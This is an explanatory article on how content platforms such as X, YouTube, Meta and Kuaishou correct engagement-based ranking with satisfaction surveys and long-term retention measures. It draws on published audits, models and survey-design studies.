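# Satisfaction Surveys and Long-Term Measures as Correctives to Engagement Signals

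## Engagement signals, satisfaction surveys and long-term measures

A content platform such as YouTube, X or Instagram holds far more material than anyone could look through, so software called a recommender system chooses what each person sees. Recommender systems learn mostly from behaviour, such as what people click, how long they watch, and what they like or skip. Platforms can record behaviour cheaply and in enormous quantities, but it can mislead them, because people click on and watch a good deal that they later say they did not value. Platforms have two main ways of correcting for this. They can survey a small sample of viewers about a video or post and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, or they can judge the system by a longer-term measure, usually whether people come back over the following days, weeks or months.

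### How a platform assembles a feed

A feed is the ranked list of items a person sees when opening a service. X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of how a feed is assembled because it is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

The work starts with gathering candidates. X draws them from two pools: posts by accounts that the person follows, and posts from everywhere else that a retrieval model picks out. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code, puts the total at a few thousand posts per request. A second model then estimates, for every candidate, how likely this particular person is to take each of about sixty actions, such as liking the post, replying, copying its link, muting its author or reporting it. The software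 multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the products. This weighted sum is the ranking formula:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + w₃ × P(action 3) + …

P(action) is the predicted probability that this person will take the action on this item, and w is the weight the platform has set for that action. A few terms are predicted amounts, such as seconds spent looking, rather than probabilities. The items with the highest scores go to the top.

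X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), a like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the link 20. Tapping "not interested" counts −43.2 and reporting the post −234. Suppose three posts compete for one person's attention and only four of the sixty terms matter. The example below uses X's weights and invented probabilities.

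| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political claim | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.293 |
| Long explainer on pensions | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.00001 | 0.198 |
| Photo of a friend's dog | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.168 |

The angry claim scores 0.03 + 0.30 + 0.08 − 0.117 = 0.293. It ranks first almost entirely because the person is much more likely to reply to it than to the other posts, though that chance is still only 6%. The dog photo ranks last, even though it is by far the post the person is most likely to like. The order is also sensitive to small changes in the predictions. If the predicted chance of a report had been one in a thousand instead of one in two thousand, the claim would have scored 0.176 and ranked below the explainer.

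The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that one viewer will take the corresponding action. It does not count past likes or reports, so the weights do not mean that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), a misreading that spread quickly in August. As Antipov explains, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to affect the score at all.

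After computing the sum, X lowers the score of an author's second and later posts, multiplies posts from accounts the person does not follow by 0.75, and shuffles the list a little for variety. It keeps 50 posts and shows 35. The weights change often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick worked out from the public code that by early December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had fallen to −55.72.

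When Twitter, now X, first released its code in 2023, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that it used the same kind of system as most major platforms. He also cautioned that a post with double the score does not reach double the audience, because reach depends on how users and the system react to each other over time.

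### Engagement signals and what they miss

Every action in the example is an engagement signal, meaning a recorded action on an item, such as a click, a like, a share or time spent watching. The score does not measure whether the person was glad to have seen the post. If the angry claim draws a reply and spoils the person's evening, the system records only the reply, unless the person also taps "not interested" or mutes the author. This leads to short-term engagement bias, the tendency of a system trained on engagement signals to favour items that draw immediate action over items that people value on reflection or return for. The bias depends on people acting on impulse in ways they would not endorse after thinking about it, and how often they do so is an empirical question.

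Much of what outsiders know about alternatives to engagement signals comes from a single workshop, written up in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The workshop's 18 participants represented seven major content-ranking platforms, three universities and one institute, and some had formerly worked at an eighth platform. They spent eight hours seeking consensus on 20 propositions that the organisers had drafted beforehand. The paper is unusually valuable because several participants had run the experiments they were discussing. However, many findings appear as "one platform reported" or "participants generally believed", with no names or data, and the organisers came in believing that platforms were neglecting these signals. Where the paper cites public evidence, it lists it separately, and that part deserves more trust.

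Cunningham and colleagues conclude that engagement ranking brings people back, and that adding other signals can bring them back more. Several platforms had kept groups of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the service and came back less. But the platforms' usual ranking formulas included many terms besides predicted engagement, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the engagement terms.

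One such signal is the item-level survey, a question about a single item, such as "Was this video worth your time?" A user-level survey instead covers a person's experience of the whole service over a session, a day or longer. Engineers can train a model on many answers about individual videos to predict the answer for a new one, then give that prediction its own weight in the ranking formula. An answer about a whole week isn't tied to any one item, so it is more useful as an outcome for comparing groups of users who had different feeds.

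Item-level surveys have a statistical advantage over likes and comments. A small minority of users produces most likes and comments, whereas a platform can choose at random whom to survey and about which items. This advantage shrinks when people ignore the survey, because those who answer differ from those who don't, a problem called non-response bias. The usual remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each answer in inverse proportion to the estimated chance that the person would respond. Even with a perfect sample, the answers cover only a tiny fraction of what people see, so engineers use them to train a satisfaction model that predicts how a given person would answer about a given item. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item-level surveys this way.

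### Return visits, A/B tests and holdouts

Retention is whether, or how often, people return to a service over a stated period. (Video-makers also use the word for the share of a video that viewers watch.) Platforms commonly track it as the number of people active on a given day or in a given month. People decide whether to return after they have experienced the last visit, so retention ought to partly reflect how that visit went. But it is still a measure of behaviour, and a habit that someone would rather break also shows up as good retention.

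Retention is awkward to put into a ranking formula because a person returns, or doesn't, after seeing hundreds of items. Engineers therefore look for a long-term proxy, a quantity they can measure now to predict a later outcome such as retention.

Platforms use A/B tests to find out whether a change helps. Randomly chosen users get the changed system, and the rest keep the old one. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. Platforms typically run these tests for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch.

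A holdout is a random group of users that a platform keeps on an older or reduced version for months or years to detect slow effects. Teams often judge six months or a year of work by comparing everyone else with this group.

The length of an experiment can change its conclusion. YouTube once lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, and watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group, according to the engineer responsible, who is quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Because watch time fell at first, a team running a two-week test might well have dropped the idea.

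The different time horizons also make it hard to say what a platform "maximises". A company can at the same time set itself a goal of daily active users, reward a team for gains over a holdout, approve launches on two weeks of clicks and impressions, and rank individual posts by predicted likes. Critics' claim that a platform optimises for engagement and the platform's reply that it optimises for long-term value may therefore both be accurate.

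### YouTube from clicks to valued watchtime

YouTube is the leading case because it has changed its target twice and explained why each time. In 2008 it ranked videos by popularity and collected them on one "Trending" page, which few people watched. By early 2011 its search and recommendation team, newly led by the engineer Cristos Goodrow, prioritised video views above everything else and used machine learning to maximise clicks. Views surged, and according to Business Insider this looked like success until the team studied how the approach was affecting viewers.

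Goodrow later gave an example in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a post on the company's blog. A viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise them, but it shows a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. The next two videos are similar. A system that maximises clicks would rank this outcome above finding the footage on the first try, because the viewer clicked more.

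In 2012 YouTube began basing its recommendations on watch time. It told its video-makers that the old design had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that people actually watched, and that it would now suggest videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including time spent on the videos that followed. Immediately afterwards, views dropped by 20% and time spent watching rose. The company took the increase as a sign that viewers were happier, and also said that longer viewing meant more revenue for its partners.

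The workshop write-up credits the switch with a long-term rise in retention and cites Goodrow's post. The post reports the 20% drop but gives no retention figure, so the evidence for the rise is at best the company's own assertion.

Watch time had the same flaw as clicks, though a milder one. Critics inside and outside the company told Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, that it had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Jim McFadden, an engineer on YouTube's recommendation system, thought a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace was really good, but noticed that "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this". Arab News reported in 2017 that YouTube had responded by surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version of the survey asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor"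 or "one of the worst". YouTube was also giving less weight to thumbs up and thumbs down, which people use for many different reasons. Arab News dated the new measure to January 2017, but a spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the system had turned to satisfaction in 2016.

By 2021 YouTube called this measure "valued watchtime" and defined it as time spent on videos that viewers rated four or five stars out of five. Someone who watches three videos for 10, 20 and 30 minutes and rates them five, three and four stars has a watch time of 60 minutes and a valued watchtime of 40. Most people never see a survey for most of what they watch, so YouTube trained a model on survey answers to predict the rest. It checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training.

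YouTube acknowledges that its satisfaction survey has limits. People can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so the company overrides the satisfaction signals in such cases, using classifiers trained on human evaluators' judgements to demote what it calls borderline content. Bergen and Shaw describe two further problems: loyal audiences who give glowing survey answers to stars whom advertisers find troubling, and groups of viewers who submit bad ratings as a protest. A predicted star rating measures approval among the people who watch a video, which may be what a platform wants for music or comedy but is not enough for news.

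In 2026, YouTube describes its system in broader terms. It tells video-makers that the system has two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". It lists surveys among the main signals because they help the system understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". Its public overview, *Recommendations*, lists survey feedback alongside viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes and subscriptions. The phrase "valued watchtime" appears in none of these three sources. YouTube still spelled out the four-star rule in its January 2022 overview, but it is unclear whether the cut-off survives.

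YouTube does not publish its weights either. When Bergen and Shaw asked in 2019 how it used its metrics to rank videos, it declined to say. Goodrow writes that there is no set formula because the importance of each signal varies with the viewer. If someone shares every video, even those they rate one star, he says the system gives their shares less weight. YouTube's engineers have described some of their ranking models in research papers, but an outsider cannot tell whether a predicted five-star answer counts for more than ten extra minutes of predicted viewing or far less.

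After more than a decade of this work, it therefore remains an open question whether satisfaction surveys and long-term measures reduce short-term engagement bias, by how much, and on what evidence. It is also an open question whether the same method would carry over to generated images, music and stories. Developers of generative models already collect thumbs and star ratings from users. They can use ratings like these to build a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the generative model to raise that score. This training changes what the model makes, whereas a feed only reorders existing videos, so any gap between the ratings and what people value affects the work itself.

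## How far engagement departs from what people say they value

Correcting short-term engagement bias makes sense only if the bias is large enough to matter. This is hard to show because the usual evidence of what people want is their behaviour, and the doubt is about whether behaviour reflects what they want. Economists separate *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people choose, from *stated preferences*, which people report. A ranking formula made of engagement signals relies on revealed preferences. Researchers have studied the gap between stated and revealed preferences with theoretical models and by asking people about the posts in their own feeds.

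### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or hopes someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be a safer guess. The paper assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the result does not depend on advertising or greed.

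In the model, two selves determine whether a person keeps going through a stream of items. If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the considered self decides, weighing what further items are likely to give against what the person could be doing elsewhere. The considered self also decides whether to open the service at all, taking into account how the impulsive self will behave.

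The result depends on four quantities. The average value of an item to the considered self is v, and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability q, which the paper calls the span of its interest. An item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness" and this section calls "pull".

A session then falls into two stretches. While the considered self is still interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that the person keeps going only as long as each item hooks the impulsive self. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the two stretches gives:

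items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the person stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose an item is worth 1.5 on average, the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere, and q is 0.9, so the person really wants ten items. The platform then changes only the pull of its items.

| Pull (p) | Items per session | Net value to the person |
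|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (the person has quit) |

Engagement rises by 40% and net value falls by 80% from the first row to the fourth. The person leaves for good when the pull is just above 0.83. A platform that tracked only session length would see steady growth and then a sudden departure. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people, often among the heaviest users, who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

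If the pull stays at zero and q rises to about 0.93, the person wants 14 items. The session is again 14 items long, but the net value is 7 instead of 1. Session length alone cannot distinguish these two cases, so the platform needs other information about what people get from the items.

Pull is not always harmful, because items that hook people may also be better. If the average value rises from 1.5 to 1.7 as the pull goes from 0 to 0.5, the person's net value rises from 5 to 6. If the platform keeps raising both at the same rate, the gain disappears and the person quits before the pull reaches 0.9. Engagement is therefore a good guide over only part of the range.

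The model shows how engagement and value could diverge, but not that they do. It assumes that people correctly judge what a visit will be worth to them and that the mix of items stays the same throughout a session. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect real systems to drift towards pull. Fast reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from one person to the next, which makes them easier to predict, so a system trained for accurate prediction will rely on them. The argument is conceptual, and the paper presents no new data.

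### The Twitter audit

The most direct test of the gap is an audit of Twitter by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Over two weeks in February 2023, they used CloudResearch Connect, a site where people do paid online tasks, to recruit American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

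Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed, as a chronological feed for comparison. That feed depends on the participant's own choice of whom to follow, so any difference between the two feeds reflects more than that choice. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both.

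Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. They reported which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also judged how far left or right the tweet leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. Finally, for each tweet, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" to whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. This last question is an item-level survey, and its answers are the stated preferences.

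The final sample was 806 people, who could take part once in each of four waves and supplied 1,730 sets of ratings in total. A preprint with the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that these came from 2,504 sign-ups. Most of the other sign-ups were lost because the extension failed, people declined to use it, or they missed an attention check.

The table gives the main differences, measured in standard deviations, which show how much participants' average ratings of the chronological feed varied from person to person. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

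| Engagement feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement feed was also more partisan (+0.24) and more hostile to the other political side (+0.24). Its tweets left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). The researchers had expected the feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms tune their ranking to bring people back. Readers did report slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

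The last row of the table bears most directly on short-term engagement bias, and its results are mixed. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ones the engagement ranking picked, and they liked its picks less only when the subject was politics. But the overall preference looks small next to the ranking's effect on use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a paper in which people whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than people with the engagement ranking.

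The sample was younger than Twitter's users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more Democratic (56% compared with 43%). Participants also rated twenty tweets one after another, whereas people on Twitter scroll past most of what they see. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets' emotions and politics, and its labels gave the same broad pattern. These labels help guard against participants misjudging the tweets, but they can't verify whether participants wanted to see them.

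### Re-ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated selecting tweets by participants' stated preferences. They scored a "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, then kept the ten highest-scoring of each participant's roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random. This analysis was exploratory because it was not in their registered plan.

The re-ranked feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side. A platform that gave people what they asked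 for might therefore show them a calmer feed with a narrower range of politics.

This drawback may be smaller in practice. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them, so civil posts from the other side may have been rare in that pool. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers saw no more of their own side than in the existing feeds. They also note that Agan and co-authors, who studied Facebook, found the opposite pattern for race and religion, with ranking by stated preference reducing people's exposure to their own group.

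*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) offers a little evidence on the same point. The researchers asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to put together an ideal news feed for an imaginary person. Participants gave weight to accuracy and diversity, and rated their feeds as more satisfying than one that maximised engagement. The study recruited only people whose behaviour had already departed from their stated preferences, so it cannot show how common the gap is. People may also make nobler choices for someone else than for themselves.

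### Newer measurements on X, Facebook and Kuaishou

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) also studied X, but with a different measure. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They asked participants what they valued in life, using a standard list of 19 basic values such as tradition, caring and personal achievement. A language model trained on human judgements estimated which values each post expressed.

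The researchers compared each person's own ranking of the values with the ranking implied by the feed. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. For posts from accounts that participants followed, the average was 0.30, so people had broadly chosen accounts that matched their values. For the values that X's ranking promoted from among those same posts, the average was −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported for Democrats, but the correlation for Republicans is close to zero.

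Epstein and colleagues then looked at what participants did over the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts correlated with people's stated values at 0.22 to 0.41, depending on the action and the party, but replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). X's August 2026 weights counted a reply ten times as much as a like, so users who argue with disagreeable posts may be causing the system to show them more of those posts. Epstein and colleagues propose this loop as an explanation and say that it still needs a causal test. The behavioural data are also thin, covering 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement.

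Evidence from Facebook suggests that the gap extends beyond politics. In a 2018 passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen viewers how well a short video matched their interests. Meta compared the answers with its older rules for inferring interest, and viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches those rules had identified.

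That figure means little without knowing what share of the videos were matches. Meta also reports that the rules found 45.4% of the true matches and classified 59.5% of all videos correctly. Together, the three figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches, so the rules were right about nine points more often than picking videos at random would have been.

Watch time can fail to reflect dislike even when people object to a video strongly enough to complain. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, studied a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service with more than 300 million daily users. Among the 7,601 people in the cleaned data who had pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once, the share of a video watched had the same distribution for rejected videos as for the rest. In the few cases where someone rejected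 a video only on the second viewing, average watch time rose from half a second on the first viewing to nearly 11 seconds on the second. The researchers suggest that people watch objectionable material more carefully before reporting it. A ranking formula that rewards watch time would count those extra seconds in the video's favour.

### Anchoring value to a rare signal

Platforms can also try to estimate value without a survey. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this using data on notifications that Twitter had sent to millions of users. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each notification, and every click, reply or retweet as evidence about it. To estimate how strong each piece of evidence is, they needed one action whose meaning they were willing to assume, which they call the anchor. They chose pressing the "See less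 often" button, and assumed that nobody who presses it valued the tweet.

A simplified example with invented numbers assumes, as the researchers did, that people value half of all notifications. If people press the button on 1% of all notifications, and only on unwanted ones, they press it on 2% of the unwanted ones. If they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they retweet, a tenth of that rate, then about a tenth of the retweeted notifications were unwanted and people valued the other 90%.

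The shortcut fails when people take an action on the way to pressing "See less often". For example, they often open a tweet to see what it is before pressing the button. If they press it on 3% of the notifications they open, the same calculation implies that 150% of those notifications were unwanted, which is impossible. Milli, Belli and Hardt had this problem with their simplest model, which gave impossible values for almost every action. Their full model accounts for people seeing, clicking or opening a notification before rejecting it. Its estimates of the chance that someone valued a tweet were 0.65 after a click, 0.84 after following a link, 0.93 after a reply and 0.95 after lingering for more than 12 seconds.

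The method replaces dozens of hand-set weights with one assumption, and engineers can re-run it whenever habits change. But the choice of anchor determines what "value" means. The three authors rejected likes as an anchor because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. With "See less often" as the anchor, value nearly means "did not annoy the person enough to press the button". This may be why replies score so high, even though Epstein and colleagues found them the action least in line with people's values. Someone who enjoys an argument, or cannot resist one, has little reason to press the button. The three authors recommended checking the estimates against surveys, but reported testing only whether the relationships inside the model made sense. Later work on short videos, including *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), also treats value as a hidden quantity that engagement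 measures imperfectly.

### Whether to believe the survey or the behaviour

Most of these comparisons take people's answers as the standard, which economists have long been wary of doing. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, stated preferences can fail to predict behaviour, and people may give the answer they think a researcher wants. Some people ask for documentaries because they would like to be the kind of person who watches them. Others tap any option to dismiss the question. A gap between survey answers and behaviour therefore does not show which is wrong, and a platform that trusted the survey could build a feed that matches people's answers but that few people use.

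The objection that people answer surveys carelessly is the easier one to address. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, asked Kuaishou viewers whether they were satisfied with a video. Viewers who said yes engaged with that video more than they usually did, and viewers who said no engaged less. Random answers would not produce this link. They would also tend to blur any difference between two feeds, so they are a poor explanation for the lower ratings of political tweets in the Twitter audit. The Kuaishou result also limits the gap between engagement and satisfaction, since it means that engagement carries real information about satisfaction.

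Aspiration is harder to rule out, but the participants' answers in the audit were probably sincere, because they were unflattering. People who wanted to look good would presumably have asked to hear from both sides and to see less abuse of their opponents. The participants' answers instead produced a feed with fewer opponents in it and about as much abuse of them as before.

The results from X also suggest that only some behaviour conflicts with what people say they value. Their stated values agreed with whom they followed and what they liked and reposted, but not with what they replied to or what the ranking promoted. The behaviour that agreed was the more deliberate part, as the two-selves model would predict. A finding on regret in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) points in a similar direction: exceeding the time people had meant to spend on social media predicted regret about twice as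 strongly as session length did.

Survey answers can still miss part of what people want, because people often leave out things that matter to them until somebody prompts them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviewed people about the feed they wanted and raised cases they had not thought of. Afterward, 48% of participants preferred the resulting feed, while 29% still preferred the alternative.

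Data alone cannot settle the last part of the dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered self's wishes are the person's real preferences. Someone who believes that an evening of silly videos is a good evening, whatever the viewer says about it the next morning, can reject that assumption without getting any fact wrong. Platforms do not have to choose one side, because a ranking formula can give weight to both engagement and survey answers. How much weight the survey answers should get depends partly on how trustworthy they are, which depends on what the survey asks and when.

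## Choosing the survey question and the moment to ask it

A platform that surveys its viewers has to decide what the question is about, what it should measure, which answers to offer and when to ask it. These decisions affect who answers and what the answers mean, so two companies that both say they rank videos by satisfaction can be measuring quite different things.

### One video, one session or the whole service

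Engineers train satisfaction models on item-level surveys because each answer is about a particular video. But some complaints aren't about any one video. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube asked viewers in 2023, "Which of the following have you experienced on your YouTube homepage today?" The options included too many clickbait videos, too many videos with spoilers and too few videos from new topics or channels. A viewer could be happy with each of twenty celebrity interviews and still tick "Too many videos from celebrities".

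Other platforms ask people about a visit the next time they open the service. The delay gives people time to judge the whole visit, but those who never return don't see the question.

In *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling*, Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke (2023) describe how hard it is to find a good moment for a session survey. They repeated an earlier Spotify study on Videoland, a Dutch video-streaming service with a little over a million users. Spotify had surveyed listeners when they returned to the homepage mid-session. Videoland's viewers usually pick one film or series and then leave, and its designers thought a question between episodes would be too intrusive. The researchers therefore asked "How happy are you with your experience on the homepage today?" after seven seconds on the homepage. Many people would not have started a film by then, so their answers could only be about the homepage.

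Bénédict and colleagues also asked people why they had come, because the same behaviour can have different meanings. Someone who plays three trailers and leaves may have failed to find a film, or may have been choosing one for the family to watch that evening. The question may have changed what people did. One possible answer was wanting to add something to their watchlist, and people who saw the question bookmarked 0.09 titles per session, compared with 0.03 across all sessions. They suggest that watchlist users were more willing to answer, or that some discovered the watchlist by reading the survey.

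User-level surveys cover longer periods. One by Meta asked people whether they had come across bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes often shift answers to specific questions like these but hardly affect general satisfaction with a service. Facebook staff wrote in 2020 that such general measures were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

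Long-running surveys also tire people out. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, describe POPROX, a personalised daily newsletter they built to study news recommendation. Many subscribers read only the headlines, so their clicks are weak evidence of whether they liked the selection. The researchers therefore sent a short weekly survey that rotated through topics, sometimes asking about the past week and sometimes about one newsletter. They kept each topic to a single question and still got very few answers.

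### What the question measures

Platforms have tried at least five kinds of item-level question.

| Question | Where | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Kuaishou | The experience of watching it |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | Meta | A judgement, looking back, on time spent |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Facebook Reels | Fit with the person's tastes |
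| "Is this kind of post good for the world?" | Facebook | Effects on other people |
| How likely are you to come back for more posts like this? (paraphrased) | Meta | A forecast of one's own behaviour |

Li and colleagues chose the satisfaction question for Kuaishou because they wanted to measure people's immediate experience of the current video. They argue that questions about interests capture longer-lasting tastes, and that questions about values capture underlying attitudes. Their choice makes sense for a model that has to predict how people will react to a video, but a question about immediate experience may miss part of the difference between what people enjoy at the time and what they value on reflection.

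"Worth your time" comes closer to it. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, an item benefits a person only if its value exceeds the value of spending the same time elsewhere. This question invites that comparison, at least implicitly, and the other four do not. A person can be satisfied with a video, find it matches their interests and expect to come back for more, but still wish they had slept instead.

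Matching someone's interests also involves more than matching topics. Meta found that people's sense of a match depended on a video's audio, production style and mood, and on their reasons for watching, which rules based only on topic would miss.

None of the first three questions covers the effect on anyone other than the viewer. Fortune (2019) quoted Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who studies YouTube, on why approval from loyal fans shows little: "At a certain point, people are preaching to the choir". Her example was Red Ice TV, a channel whose critics accuse it of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Facebook's "good for the world" question does cover effects on other people, but the channel's fans would presumably say yes to that too. Only a sample that goes beyond the regular audience would reach people likely to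 disagree.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of subject. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up had often found that asking people whether a post angered them gave very different results from asking whether it would anger others. Survey designers have long asked about others because people may more readily admit that others would be angry than that they themselves are, but the answers are then guesses about other people.

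A platform may also want to know what was wrong with a video. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe two surveys that TikTok runs in its feed. One asks whether people liked a video they recently watched. The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok, and anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" then sees a list of reasons, such as sexually suggestive, hateful, violent, spammy or uninteresting. YouTube's star survey also asks viewers for their reasons if they give one, two, four or five stars. Those who give four or five can say, for example, that the video was inspirational or meaningful.

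### Why answers bunch at four and five

Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. One reason is that many questions set a low bar. Most people can agree that a free, recommended video they have just watched was worth their time, so the question hardly separates "somewhat" from "very". The people who answer may also be happier with the service than those who ignore the survey. On Videoland, 44% of respondents chose the happiest of five faces, and the researchers' modelling results imply that about 81% chose one of the top two.

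When answers bunch at the top of the scale, they are less useful for ranking, which depends on telling good videos apart. On a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely", a pleasant video and the best video of the month might both get a 5, and a model trained on those answers can't learn which to show first. Bunching also weakens measures like YouTube's valued watchtime, which would be almost the same as ordinary watch time if nearly every video got four or five stars.

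In a survey from around 2018, YouTube responded by spreading out the favourable end of the scale. The options were "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". On this scale a pleasant video might get a 2 and the best video of the month a 5. But "not good" is the only option for videos people didn't like, so a dull video and an upsetting one get the same answer. The scale is therefore much less useful for finding videos to demote than for finding excellent ones to promote. YouTube's 2021 account of its system describes star ratings, so the worded scale was either one of several versions or an earlier one that has since been replaced.

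Answers to the interest question may bunch less. In Meta's Reels survey, only about 39% of the videos counted as matches after Meta reduced the five-point answers to two classes. That figure depends on the cutoff between the classes, which Meta did not give in its post.

Most platforms end up with a yes-or-no label, however many options they offer, but they differ in how they treat neutral answers. Kuaishou offers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain", on the grounds that a forced choice adds noise. TikTok also offers three options, but its model learns to predict only "I don't like it" and groups the neutral answer with "I like it". Meta's researchers left neutral answers out of their model for the intention-to-return question because including them made it worse at separating positive from negative answers. That model therefore never learns from people who had no strong view, and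 there may be many of them on a feed of short videos.

### When the question appears

Kuaishou shows its survey question at the bottom of the screen after someone has watched at least 7 seconds or half of the video. Li and colleagues wanted every answer to rest on a meaningful amount of viewing. Viewers can answer with one tap while the video continues. The question appears on only about 0.5% of video views, and viewers respond to fewer than 2% of those, so Kuaishou gets fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views.

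The rule leaves out anyone who swipes away within the first few seconds, and they are probably the people who liked the video least. A satisfaction model trained on the remaining answers still has to score videos that the person would have abandoned. The system records the swipe, which partly makes up for the missing answer, but a survey could have shown whether the person disliked the video, had seen it before or was in a hurry. The question can also appear too early under this rule. In a one-minute video it can appear with 53 seconds left, so someone may say they are satisfied with a video that promises a reveal and never delivers it.

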